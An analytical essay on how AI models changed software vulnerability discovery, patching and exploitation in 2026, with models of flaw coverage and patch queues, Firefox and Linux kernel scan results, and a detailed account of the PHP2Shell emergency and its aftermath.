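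Chauvin calls the same change a move from sparse to dense search. In sparse search (the first row of the table), each side examines a small part of the code, and seldom the same part. In dense search (the last two rows), AI examines nearly all of it. Chauvin also thinks that people who review the same code with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws. That is plausible, but he offers it as an intuition, and the overlap would be smaller if an attacker used a different model or better instructions.

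### Few flaws or many?

In 2005, long before these models existed, the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise his argument, a flaw that a defender finds is unlikely to be one that an attacker has also found, so defensive searching barely reduces the attackers' supply. The formula gives the same result when coverage is low. If attackers know 2% of the flaws and defenders fix flaws at random, defenders have to fix fifty, on average, to take one away from attackers. If attackers know 90%, almost every fix takes one away. Rescorla was therefore describing the left side of the hump. He may have been right about the software of his day, but his argument may not apply to software that everyone can search thoroughly.

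The research organisation RAND later studied a collection of zero-days and their exploits. According to the security company Flashpoint, RAND found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of Black Hat slides by one of RAND's researchers, gives two possible reasons why flaws lasted so long and why a second party rarely found the same one. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people rarely come across the same one, or they may be few but hard to find.

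If flaws are few and hard to find, a good enough model will find them and fewer will remain, but if they are plentiful, fixing thousands may hardly reduce what attackers can find next. RAND's evidence fits both explanations.

Rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second party, was more common in reports sent to software makers. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different people or organisations had reported the same flaw, using a collection of more than 2,600. The overall rate was 12.7%, above earlier estimates of 1% to 9%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The first version of the study had put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher, but the researchers then checked the records by hand and found that Google's own testing software had generated many of the supposed duplicates.

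If searches are independent, the rediscovery rate in the formula equals the other searchers' coverage. A rate of 12.7% would then put coverage at about 13% and the software of that period well to the left of the peak. At 13% on each side, a program with 1,000 flaws leaves attackers about 113, and better tools for everyone would raise that number. This estimate is rough because searchers tend to find the same obvious flaws, so the rate overstates coverage of the rest. The rate also misses many rediscoveries, because criminals and spies don't report what they find and researchers have little reason to report a flaw that somebody has already fixed.

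The timing of rediscovery may be more informative than the rate. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports arrived within a month of the first. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. This suggests that researchers often turn to the same code or technique at about the same time. A new AI model could cause far more of these near-simultaneous discoveries, because thousands of people would start searching with it in the same week. If so, defenders who get the model first could find many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find soon afterwards.

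### What fuzzing left behind

Fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI vulnerability discovery, and Carlini and colleagues expect defence to win mainly because defenders adopted it. Google built ClusterFuzz, its testing system for Chrome, to find flaws before attackers could, and Herr and colleagues counted the flaws it found as real discoveries. But preparing each program for fuzzing took so much labour that fuzzing did not bring the software industry to dense search.

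Chauvin notes that Google's fuzzing service for open-source software publishes reports on which code it reaches, and that attackers use this kind of information to concentrate on the code it misses. Two people who fuzz the same code in the same way find much the same flaws, which by itself would favour defenders, but attackers avoid that overlap by choosing different code.

Developers have fuzzed Firefox for years, and fuzzing still finds new flaws in it while missing others. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a sample of the flaws that AI models found in the browser. One was fifteen years old and another twenty. Fuzzers had missed a third for years because triggering it required a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a number that Firefox used to lay out the page. Fuzzing and other older methods found roughly 37 of the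 other flaws that Mozilla fixed that April.

Fuzzing therefore supports only part of the hopeful view. Defenders adopt new search tools and keep using them, but even in a heavily fuzzed program, many flaws of other kinds remained until a different tool found them. Repeated scans of the same code could show whether AI can find nearly all of a program's flaws.

### One browser, several models

Firefox is the best-documented case. Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Three AI models then searched the browser for more, one after another.

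| When | Model | Flaws found | Rated high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in two weeks | 22 | 14 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 |
| Announced November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Total not given | 81 |

The first search was small, but Anthropic pointed out that the 14 high-severity flaws it found equalled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in 2025. Mozilla then built its own system for running models on Firefox's code, first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview, so the jump to 271 came from both a better model and a better system around it. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

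Even after this cleanup, OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). They used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that several generations of advanced models had already helped to harden the browser. So the earlier scans were far from finding all of its flaws.

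Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as high severity without testing whether anyone could exploit them, and most attacks on Firefox need more than one flaw. An attacker therefore couldn't necessarily take over a computer with a high-severity flaw. But if Mozilla applied the rating in the same way throughout, the counts of 180 and 81 at least cover the same kinds of flaw.

The number of fixes in each release is a poor guide to whether the supply of vulnerabilities is shrinking. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Releases are also hard to compare because Mozilla now lists separately many of the memory errors it finds itself, which it used to group under one public entry, and because it moved to a faster release schedule in September. Braun and Kerschbaumer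 (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against using public entries to measure security, since software makers don't have to publish the flaws they discover themselves.

The 81 flaws don't by themselves show that GPT-6 Cyber is better than Mythos Preview at finding deeply hidden flaws, either. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws and was directing its scans at particular files and functions. The newer model may have found some flaws simply because it scanned code that nobody had scanned before. Programmers also changed Firefox between April and November, and some of the 81 may be in code that didn't exist when Mythos Preview searched.

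A cleaner test would run two models separately on the same frozen version and count the flaws both find. If one found 100 flaws, the other found 80, and 40 were the same, the first would have found half of the second's flaws. If the models searched independently, the first would also have found about half of all the flaws, so the total would be about 200. If they tended to find the same flaws, the total would be higher. OpenAI's figure of 81 excludes flaws that people already knew about, so it can't be used in this calculation.

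### Had Mythos already found most of them?

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. He reasons that severe flaws are usually easy to see once somebody reads the right piece of code, and that Mythos Preview found the easy ones because nobody had read that code in most of these programs before.

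Mozilla made a similar observation when it released Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes the company as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If a much better searcher finds only familiar kinds of flaw, there may not be many unfamiliar kinds left to find. But the remark dates from April, and Mozilla could judge only the flaws the model had found, not those it had missed.

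The later Firefox figures fit Chauvin's guess only loosely. Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws, or 69% of the 261 that it and GPT-6 Cyber found in total. Its share of all such flaws is lower if both models missed any. The share is higher if we include flaws that earlier models and fuzzing had already removed, as Chauvin does, or exclude flaws in new code. A figure near 70% is therefore possible for Firefox, but only if GPT-6 Cyber missed very little, and nobody knows whether it did. Chauvin's weaker claim, that later models will find fewer old flaws, has been true so far in this one program.

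Chauvin thinks severe flaws are mostly superficial, with a few exceptions. These include race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and use-after-free errors, where a program goes on using memory it has already given up. According to Tamindir, 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 were use-after-free errors, as were 77 of the 108 high-severity ones. A large browser therefore appears to contain many of the flaws for which Chauvin's reasoning is weakest. His guess is more convincing for ordinary web applications, where the typical flaw is a missing check on what a user types.

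Results from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, are less reassuring. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the kernel and reproduced about 1,725. It helped researchers write working exploits for 948, each of which could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 were previously unknown. All these figures come from OpenAI. If they are accurate, earlier searches had missed many usable flaws in one of the most closely studied programs in the world.

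OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for only 166 with the same research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. This is the clearest sign that N is not a constant. The formula counts flaws that an attacker could use, and a better model can turn a harmless-looking error into a usable one. Suppose defenders have fixed 980 of 1,000 usable flaws and a new model then makes another 1,000 errors exploitable. The defenders' coverage falls from 98% to 49% even though the code hasn't changed. If defenders get the new model first, they can raise their coverage again before attackers reach the same flaws. If both get it at the same time, they start again near the worst part of the curve.

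Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro printed the remark alongside OpenAI's results, but he was describing one weekly update, and the pattern may reflect only how quickly people were sending reports. By then, OpenAI had given the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes and was still working on the others.

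Closed-source software is probably further behind. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test without access to the source code. If attackers and defenders each found that share independently, the formula would leave attackers about 241 flaws in 1,000, close to the peak. But the software's maker has the source code and should do better. If it found 80% of the flaws while attackers still found 40.3%, they would have about 81. So a company can have a large advantage over outsiders if it searches its own private code seriously.

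Some equipment has had very little attention from attackers or defenders. Help Net Security reports that when the industrial security company Dragos tried one of OpenAI's models on a simulated power plant, the model found two zero-days in engineering software. Two flaws don't show how many remain, but they suggest that Firefox, with a skilled security team and early access to the best models, may be much further along the curve than the programs that run a power station. An average across all software could look reassuring even if some programs were still near the peak.

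### Small flaws that work together

Counting flaws one at a time also misses attacks that combine several. An attacker usually needs at least two flaws to break into Firefox, one to take over the process that displays a web page and then another to escape the sandbox that restricts what that process can do. Herr and colleagues observed in 2017 that intelligence agencies could combine low-value flaws into a working exploit, while less skilled groups had to wait for a single flaw that gave them direct access. With AI models, more people can now combine flaws in this way.

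Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes a laboratory test in which Epoch AI asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox. The model compromised six versions of the browser by combining several flaws. One of the flaws was unknown until the experiment, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159. According to Clubic, GPT-6 Cyber's search also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than anyone had thought. A software maker that fixes only the flaws it rates most serious may therefore leave others that attackers can combine.

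But fixing one flaw also breaks every combination that uses it. Suppose attackers have ten flaws that work for the first step of an attack and ten that work for the second, which gives them 100 possible pairs. If defenders fix half of each group, 25 pairs remain. If they fix all ten in either group, no pairs remain, so they can block these attacks even while half the flaws are still there.

Researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the templates from which the browser's more privileged code builds its objects. Mozilla's engineers made those templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. When they later read the logs of their AI searches, they found many attempts to use the same route, all of which had failed. A change like this removes flaws that nobody has found yet, so defenders don't have to find each one before attackers do.

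### New code and the supply of flaws

Even a complete search of existing code would go out of date, because programmers keep writing more. AI lets people produce far more of it, including many who couldn't recognise a security flaw. In his April essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier blamed the poor security of AI-written software partly on these users and partly on the models' training, which includes huge amounts of badly written code. He thought tools for finding flaws could also help train models to write safer code. Custom programs also have some protection because outsiders usually can't get a copy to examine, but they lose it if somebody uploads the program to a shared library.

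The number of flaws available to attackers depends on how fast new ones appear and how fast defenders fix them. For example, if programmers add 100 usable flaws a month and defenders find and fix 10% of the outstanding flaws each month, the number outstanding settles at 1,000, where 100 are added and 100 are fixed each month. If AI raises the defenders' rate to 50%, the number settles at 200. But if AI-written code also raises the number of new flaws to 500 a month, the total returns to 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones across the software industry.

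The hopeful forecasts depend on searching code before release, which would slow the arrival of new flaws. In May, Mozilla was planning to scan each change to Firefox as programmers added it. Scanning each change is much less work than searching the whole browser again, and it finds flaws while the programmer still remembers writing the code.

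## Can fixes reach users before attackers do?

A fix protects only the computers that have it installed, so the number of fixed flaws is a poor measure of how many computers are safe. Whether a fix reaches a computer before an attacker does depends on how fast each side works once someone has found the flaw.

### Why a fix can raise the danger at first

Suppose 10,000 clinics use the booking software with the unchecked surname field, and one criminal group knows about the flaw and breaks into 20 clinics a week. The maker publishes a patch, and 9,000 clinics install it within days. Any group that can compare the old and new versions of the program can now find the flaw and attack the other 1,000. If fifty groups each break into 20 clinics a week, they could get into all 1,000 in a week. The patch has protected 90% of the clinics, but for a while there are far more break-ins than before.

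*PHP2Shell*, an article by Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, points out that attackers routinely make this comparison within hours of a release. Filtering can reveal a flaw too. If a company starts blocking dangerous requests before the patch is out, an attacker can send many slightly different requests and use the blocked ones to work out what the filter is looking for. Even a warning can help attackers. The PHP Foundation pays for work on PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), it advises developers to announce the date of a security release, so that users can prepare, but never the component, the symptom or the versions involved.

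AI gives users less time to install a patch, and according to the NCSC, they already had only days in May 2025. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign against the office printing software PaperCut, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to build and run exploits for recently disclosed flaws. The attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries, and took control of the first victim's system in under four hours. At that speed, even a clinic whose computers update every night could be exposed for most of a day.

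### From report to installation

A fix goes through six stages. Somebody reports the flaw, the software's maker checks whether the report is right (triage), a programmer writes a repair, others test that it doesn't break anything, the maker releases it, and each owner installs it. So far AI has mostly sped up finding and reporting flaws, which makes more work for everyone in the later stages.

A few years ago, some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects together reported a couple of dozen critical flaws in a month. They now report about 600 in a typical month, according to Epoch AI's figures in Mother Jones. In October 2026 Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, and the Center for AI Safety reported that many of them were apparently found with Anthropic's Claude. Customers install such fixes in bundles, so the work doesn't grow in proportion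 to the number of fixes. But a company that tests updates before installing them has many more changes that might break something, and attackers can start studying all the fixes on the same day for clues to the flaws.

Small teams have the most trouble with triage. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since July and had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. A false report can take as long to check as a true one, because the team doesn't know which it is until the check is done.

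Better AI models don't automatically reduce this burden. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (June 2026) explained that many people try new security tools on PHP because it is so popular. PHP's inner workings are complex, so AI tools produce much worse results on PHP itself than on ordinary PHP libraries, and the reports are harder to understand. The engineer who wrote this had been helping other projects and had not yet found much time to help PHP itself.

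One remedy is for security engineers to check AI findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers do this and then help to write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers found hundreds of bugs across open-source projects, opened 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes in 19 projects. Many other findings were still going through coordinated disclosure. The engineers take on much of the triage and repair, but maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each change.

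### How a backlog forms

Suppose a team can fix 50 flaws a week and receives 40 findings a week, so it keeps up. If AI raises the number of findings to 120 a week, the backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 700 after ten weeks. If the team works in order of arrival, a new finding now waits fourteen weeks. If findings then fall back to 40 a week, the team can reduce the backlog by only ten a week and needs another seventy weeks to clear it. A ten-week surge in discovery can therefore leave users exposed for more than a year. In practice, teams fix the worst flaws first, which shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the rest.

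Delays also grow before a team reaches its limit, because findings arrive irregularly and some repairs take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from arrival to repair is one divided by the difference between capacity and arrivals. If a team can repair 50 findings a week and receives 40, the average is a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. If it receives 49, the average is a week, even though the team is still keeping up.

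### What happens when both sides speed up

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to attacks in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. They treat the unpatched flaws in a piece of software as a queue. A flaw joins when somebody discovers or creates it, and leaves when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it. The longer the queue, the more often attackers succeed. The researchers compare three cases, with all rates given per unit of time.

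| Case | New flaws | Patching capacity | Average queue, as a share of a reference length | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42.48% | 2.06 |
| AI makes both sides four times faster | 20 | 10 | 42.48% | 8.24 |
| AI helps only attackers | 20 | 2.5 | 80.54% | 13.23 |

The percentages compare the queue with a reference length that the researchers use for scaling, so 80.54% is not the share of systems that are vulnerable. When AI makes attackers and defenders both four times as fast, the queue stays the same length, but four times as many exploits succeed in a year. When only attackers have AI, the queue nearly doubles and successful exploits rise more than sixfold.

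The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In a steady state, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive. But in the last case 20 flaws arrive, defenders patch at most 2.5 and attackers exploit 13.23, which leaves more than four unaccounted for. The example also treats all flaws as equally serious and covers only one piece of software.

A more important assumption is that AI permanently raises the number of new flaws. If old flaws are limited in number, as the hopeful forecasts assume, their discovery should surge and then decline. Defenders who kept their faster tools would then have spare capacity, which greatly reduces exploitation in the model. In a separate example with 100 new flaws per unit of time, attackers exploited 6.79 when defenders could patch 100, but only 0.29 when defenders could patch 200. So equal speed-ups could hurt defenders during the surge but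 help them afterwards.

The researchers also fitted a fuller version of the model to 4,410 flaws that Google's fuzzing service had found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than the simple version predicts, so the average repair time can be short even when a few flaws stay open for a very long time. In simulations on the same data, varying the patching effort over time cut the average number of open flaws by over 90% with the same total budget. A small team of part-time contractors would find it hard to vary its effort so freely.

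In a second model, Cosandal and colleagues (some of whom worked on the first) let attackers attract more attackers, as might happen when criminals share a working exploit. Defenders must first discover the flaw themselves, after which it waits for a patch. The result depends on three rates. Attacker growth is the rate at which each attacker draws in others, minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave. Discovery is the rate at which defenders find the flaw. Effective patching is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive, as in the textbook queue.

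| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles both sides' capabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |

The average stays finite only if discovery and effective patching are each faster than attacker growth. In the second case, effective patching is six times faster than before, but attackers still multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. Speeding up patching further would not restore control, because defenders can't patch a flaw they haven't discovered.

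The average is unbounded because a few flaws stay open long enough for the number of attackers to become enormous. This is possible only because the model lets that number grow without limit. In a version where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. The result also depends on which rates AI changes. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers draw in others but not the rate at which they leave, so attacker growth almost quadruples. If AI multiplied the defenders' abilities by slightly more than 2.2 instead of 2, the average would be finite again, though still very large.

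### How PHP got its fix

PHP's emergency in October 2026 involved delays at almost every stage. While fixing problems found by a security audit that the PHP Foundation had commissioned in 2024, one of the foundation's programmers noticed that PHP handled memory shortages badly. According to @IT, nobody knew how to attack this weakness, so the team dealt with clearer problems first. The possible fixes also risked breaking existing programs or enabling denial-of-service attacks. The security team wanted the developers to agree on a fix, but the developers couldn't. Work "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to an account quoted by Tom's Hardware.

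The security company Calif began a new OpenAI-funded audit on 30 July 2026 and reported on 11 August that the same weakness let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, Google's security company, reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz several models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* stressed that a person at Calif had decided where to look.

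Three teams found flaws in the same part of PHP within two weeks, after it had attracted little attention for two years. A new model could make such near-simultaneous discoveries common, and criminals with similar tools might have found the flaws too.

The repair became the top priority once a working attack existed, but the release still came 71 days after Calif's report. AI tools helped check the reports and reproduce the attacks, while people judged the reports and decided on the repair. Mother Jones reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process slow and manual and thought it would not cope with the number of exploits he expected in the coming months. The PHP Foundation called the earlier delay a structural failure caused by how it makes decisions and its lack of resources. It is changing its rules so that developers can settle such disputes by majority vote and bring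 in the project's leaders earlier.

### The day before the release

The PHP team planned to release patches for the two flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. It gave the patches in advance to companies that distribute PHP so their customers could update at the same time. Fastly combined the PHP Foundation's account of what happened next with its own web traffic records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
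|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online with a wrong severity score, but without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that already contains the fix |
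| 14:00 | PHP's scheduled release; by now more than 100 internet addresses have used such tools |

Several people broke the secrecy without meaning any harm. A consultant who posted the catalogue numbers said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended his company's early release of the fix, saying he had consulted other researchers and published it for everyone, not just customers. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for theirs. But the first scanning tools had appeared almost four hours before Chainguard's release, so the release cannot have started the scanning.

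Somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier. Amazon found that one of its honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers, had recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon saying it didn't know how the attacker had got the information. The attacker could have received a leak or found the flaw independently. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, had said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix.

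Attempts increased quickly after the announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had seen thousands in the ten hours beforehand, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late on 21 October. Such counts can easily include other traffic. About a third of the requests Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws were labelled by their senders as defensive checks. Security workers were also sharing two supposed signs of the new attack, but in the hour Fastly measured, 98.6% of the requests matching one sign and 99.9% of those matching the other came from an attack on a different flaw, catalogued in 2025. Attackers evidently still thought the older flaw was worth trying.

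Many organisations shut down their websites until they could patch, and these shutdowns caused most of the visible disruption that day. The Dutch shutdowns included DigiD, the service people use to identify themselves to the government online. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) also lists the Port of Rotterdam and numerous Dutch hospitals. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some internet services, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its security advice. Most of these shutdowns were precautions. Belgium's foreign ministry, for example, closed its sites although the national cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

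### Who installed the fix

Nearly a week after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services running a fixed version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one. Censys could not see the version of more than 60 million others. Cybernews' *PHP2Shell crisis* (2026) reports that about 4.3 million services updated on each of 22 and 23 October, and that the pace then fell sharply. So more than three-quarters of the first week's updates came in two days. Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026) reports that over half of the exposed servers were still unpatched in mid-November, four weeks after the release.

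These figures could be too high or too low. Some Linux distributors add a fix to an old version without changing its number, so a safe server can look vulnerable. One machine can also run several PHP services. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of two million to more than five million exposed machines, far below Censys's count of services.

Tom's Hardware reported that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer receive updates. Censys found that almost the same share of services, 74% of those with a known version, were still vulnerable after a week. If the two counts are comparable, most owners of supported versions updated within days, and most of the systems still vulnerable were old ones that needed more than a routine update. About 7.7% of PHP sites still used version 5, whose support ended in 2018.

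In its *News Archive* (2026), the PHP team made an exception for three unsupported versions by announcing minimal fixes, but only as source code that owners have to build into a working program themselves. It also described temporary settings that block some forms of the attack, but warned that none makes a server safe. The problem will grow when version 8.2 also stops getting security updates on 31 December 2026.

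Some owners could not install the fix themselves. Customers who rented space on a shared server had to wait for the hosting company. Others had PHP inside equipment they had bought for another purpose, including firewalls and security gateways, which are meant to keep attackers out of a network. An owner may not know that such a device contains PHP, and usually has to wait for its manufacturer to release an update. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device, it stays exposed until somebody replaces or disconnects it.

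### How much damage the delay did

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Some experts now thought the threat had been overblown. A researcher quoted by TechRadar said that most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems. A common protection loads a program into random places in memory each time it starts, which makes reliable remote attacks much harder. An attacker also needs to know the exact version and build of PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

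The rush to patch may still have been necessary despite the low count. Calif's video had shown its attack working against several targets before the fix was out, so a skilled attacker might have managed the same. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, because a successful attack can look the same as a failed one from outside the server. More serious cases appeared later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point had found attacks on its own gateways going back to 30 October, in which intruders installed hidden access and destructive tools. Cybernews reports that suspected China-linked hackers also used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks' researchers at first linked a breach at a European government to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the link because they could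 not confirm how the intruders had got in.

On 19 November PHP released fixes for another 18 flaws, seven of them critical. A security company had found at least one of those with AI. The flaws affect only unusual configurations, so the fixes came out on PHP's regular four-week schedule and there was no new emergency. But every administrator had to update again, and more than half of the servers exposed in October still lacked the first fix.

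## How have attacks changed, and what still limits attackers?

Slow patching, cheap AI models and a growing list of known flaws favored attackers in 2026. They used more flaws than in 2025, and in October some of the companies that help victims of break-ins had to turn customers away. But attackers used very few of the flaws that became public, and the year's largest theft began with a tampered download and a fake job interview.

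### Twice as many flaws, but few of them used

Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts only the zero-days that attackers are known to have exploited. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's totals as 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. In September 2026 Google extended the series to the end of August and compared it with all exploited flaws. The averages below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), except those in the last row, which are calculated from totals in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

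| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| All flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Flaws Google rates as high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

August alone had 22 zero-days, which accounts for much of the rise. An average of 11 a month over eight months means about 88 in total, so the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. Even that pace would set an annual record, though not by a wide margin. Google warned that one month's total can depend on when software makers publish their fixes or on a single busy group of attackers, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). August's total is therefore not enough to establish a new trend unless later months confirm it.

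The use of n-days grew faster. Subtracting the zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves about 37 n-days in 2025, or three a month, and about 53 in the first eight months of 2026, or nearly seven a month. Google says a possible explanation is that attackers are using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits more quickly.

Defenders' discoveries can contribute to this growth. Help Net Security describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in remote-support software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days. Google didn't report whether the attackers also used AI.

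The number of flaws published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. Some projects now assign catalogue numbers automatically, which may explain part of the increase. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) notes that the Linux kernel accounted for about 5,000 entries between January 2025 and August 2026, and that Google saw no attacker use any of them as a zero-day.

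Other companies' counts differ widely. Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells threat intelligence, listed 70 flaws that attackers were actively using in August, including some catalogued in 2025. That is almost four times Google's monthly average for the year. Christiaan Beek, vice-president of the security company Rapid7, said in Cyber Daily that high-severity disclosures had doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, while confirmed exploitation had dropped slightly, to 40 flaws. Comparing one company's total with another's is not a reliable way to measure change, because the companies see different customers and apply different tests before they call a flaw exploited.

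All of them also include only attacks that somebody detected. Charrier and colleagues note that most routers and other devices at the edge of a network can't run the software that usually detects intruders, so attacks on them are probably undercounted. Detected attacks on browsers fell to historic lows in 2025, which could mean that browsers had become safer or that attackers had become better at hiding. Better detection can also raise the count even if attackers do nothing new.

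Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-days. AI may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet at finding important new ones on a large scale, or attackers may be finding many and keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely, because so many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws. But the first is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of new flaws that AI models found in Firefox and Linux. A third possibility is that attackers could get more zero-days but rarely need them.

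British figures fit this last explanation. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The NCSC gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing (deceptive messages), a stolen account, or a remote access service. Phishing and stolen accounts don't require a software flaw, and the other two routes often work with an n-day.

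### Black October

The NCSC's year and Google's series both end on 31 August, so neither covers the month that security professionals now call "Black October". *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) lists the events behind the name, including the PHP emergency, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, attacks on supermarket freezers, the theft of data from Denmark's population registry, and false warnings of nuclear attack that hackers sent through Ukraine's emergency apps. Japan's government declared a cybersecurity state of emergency.

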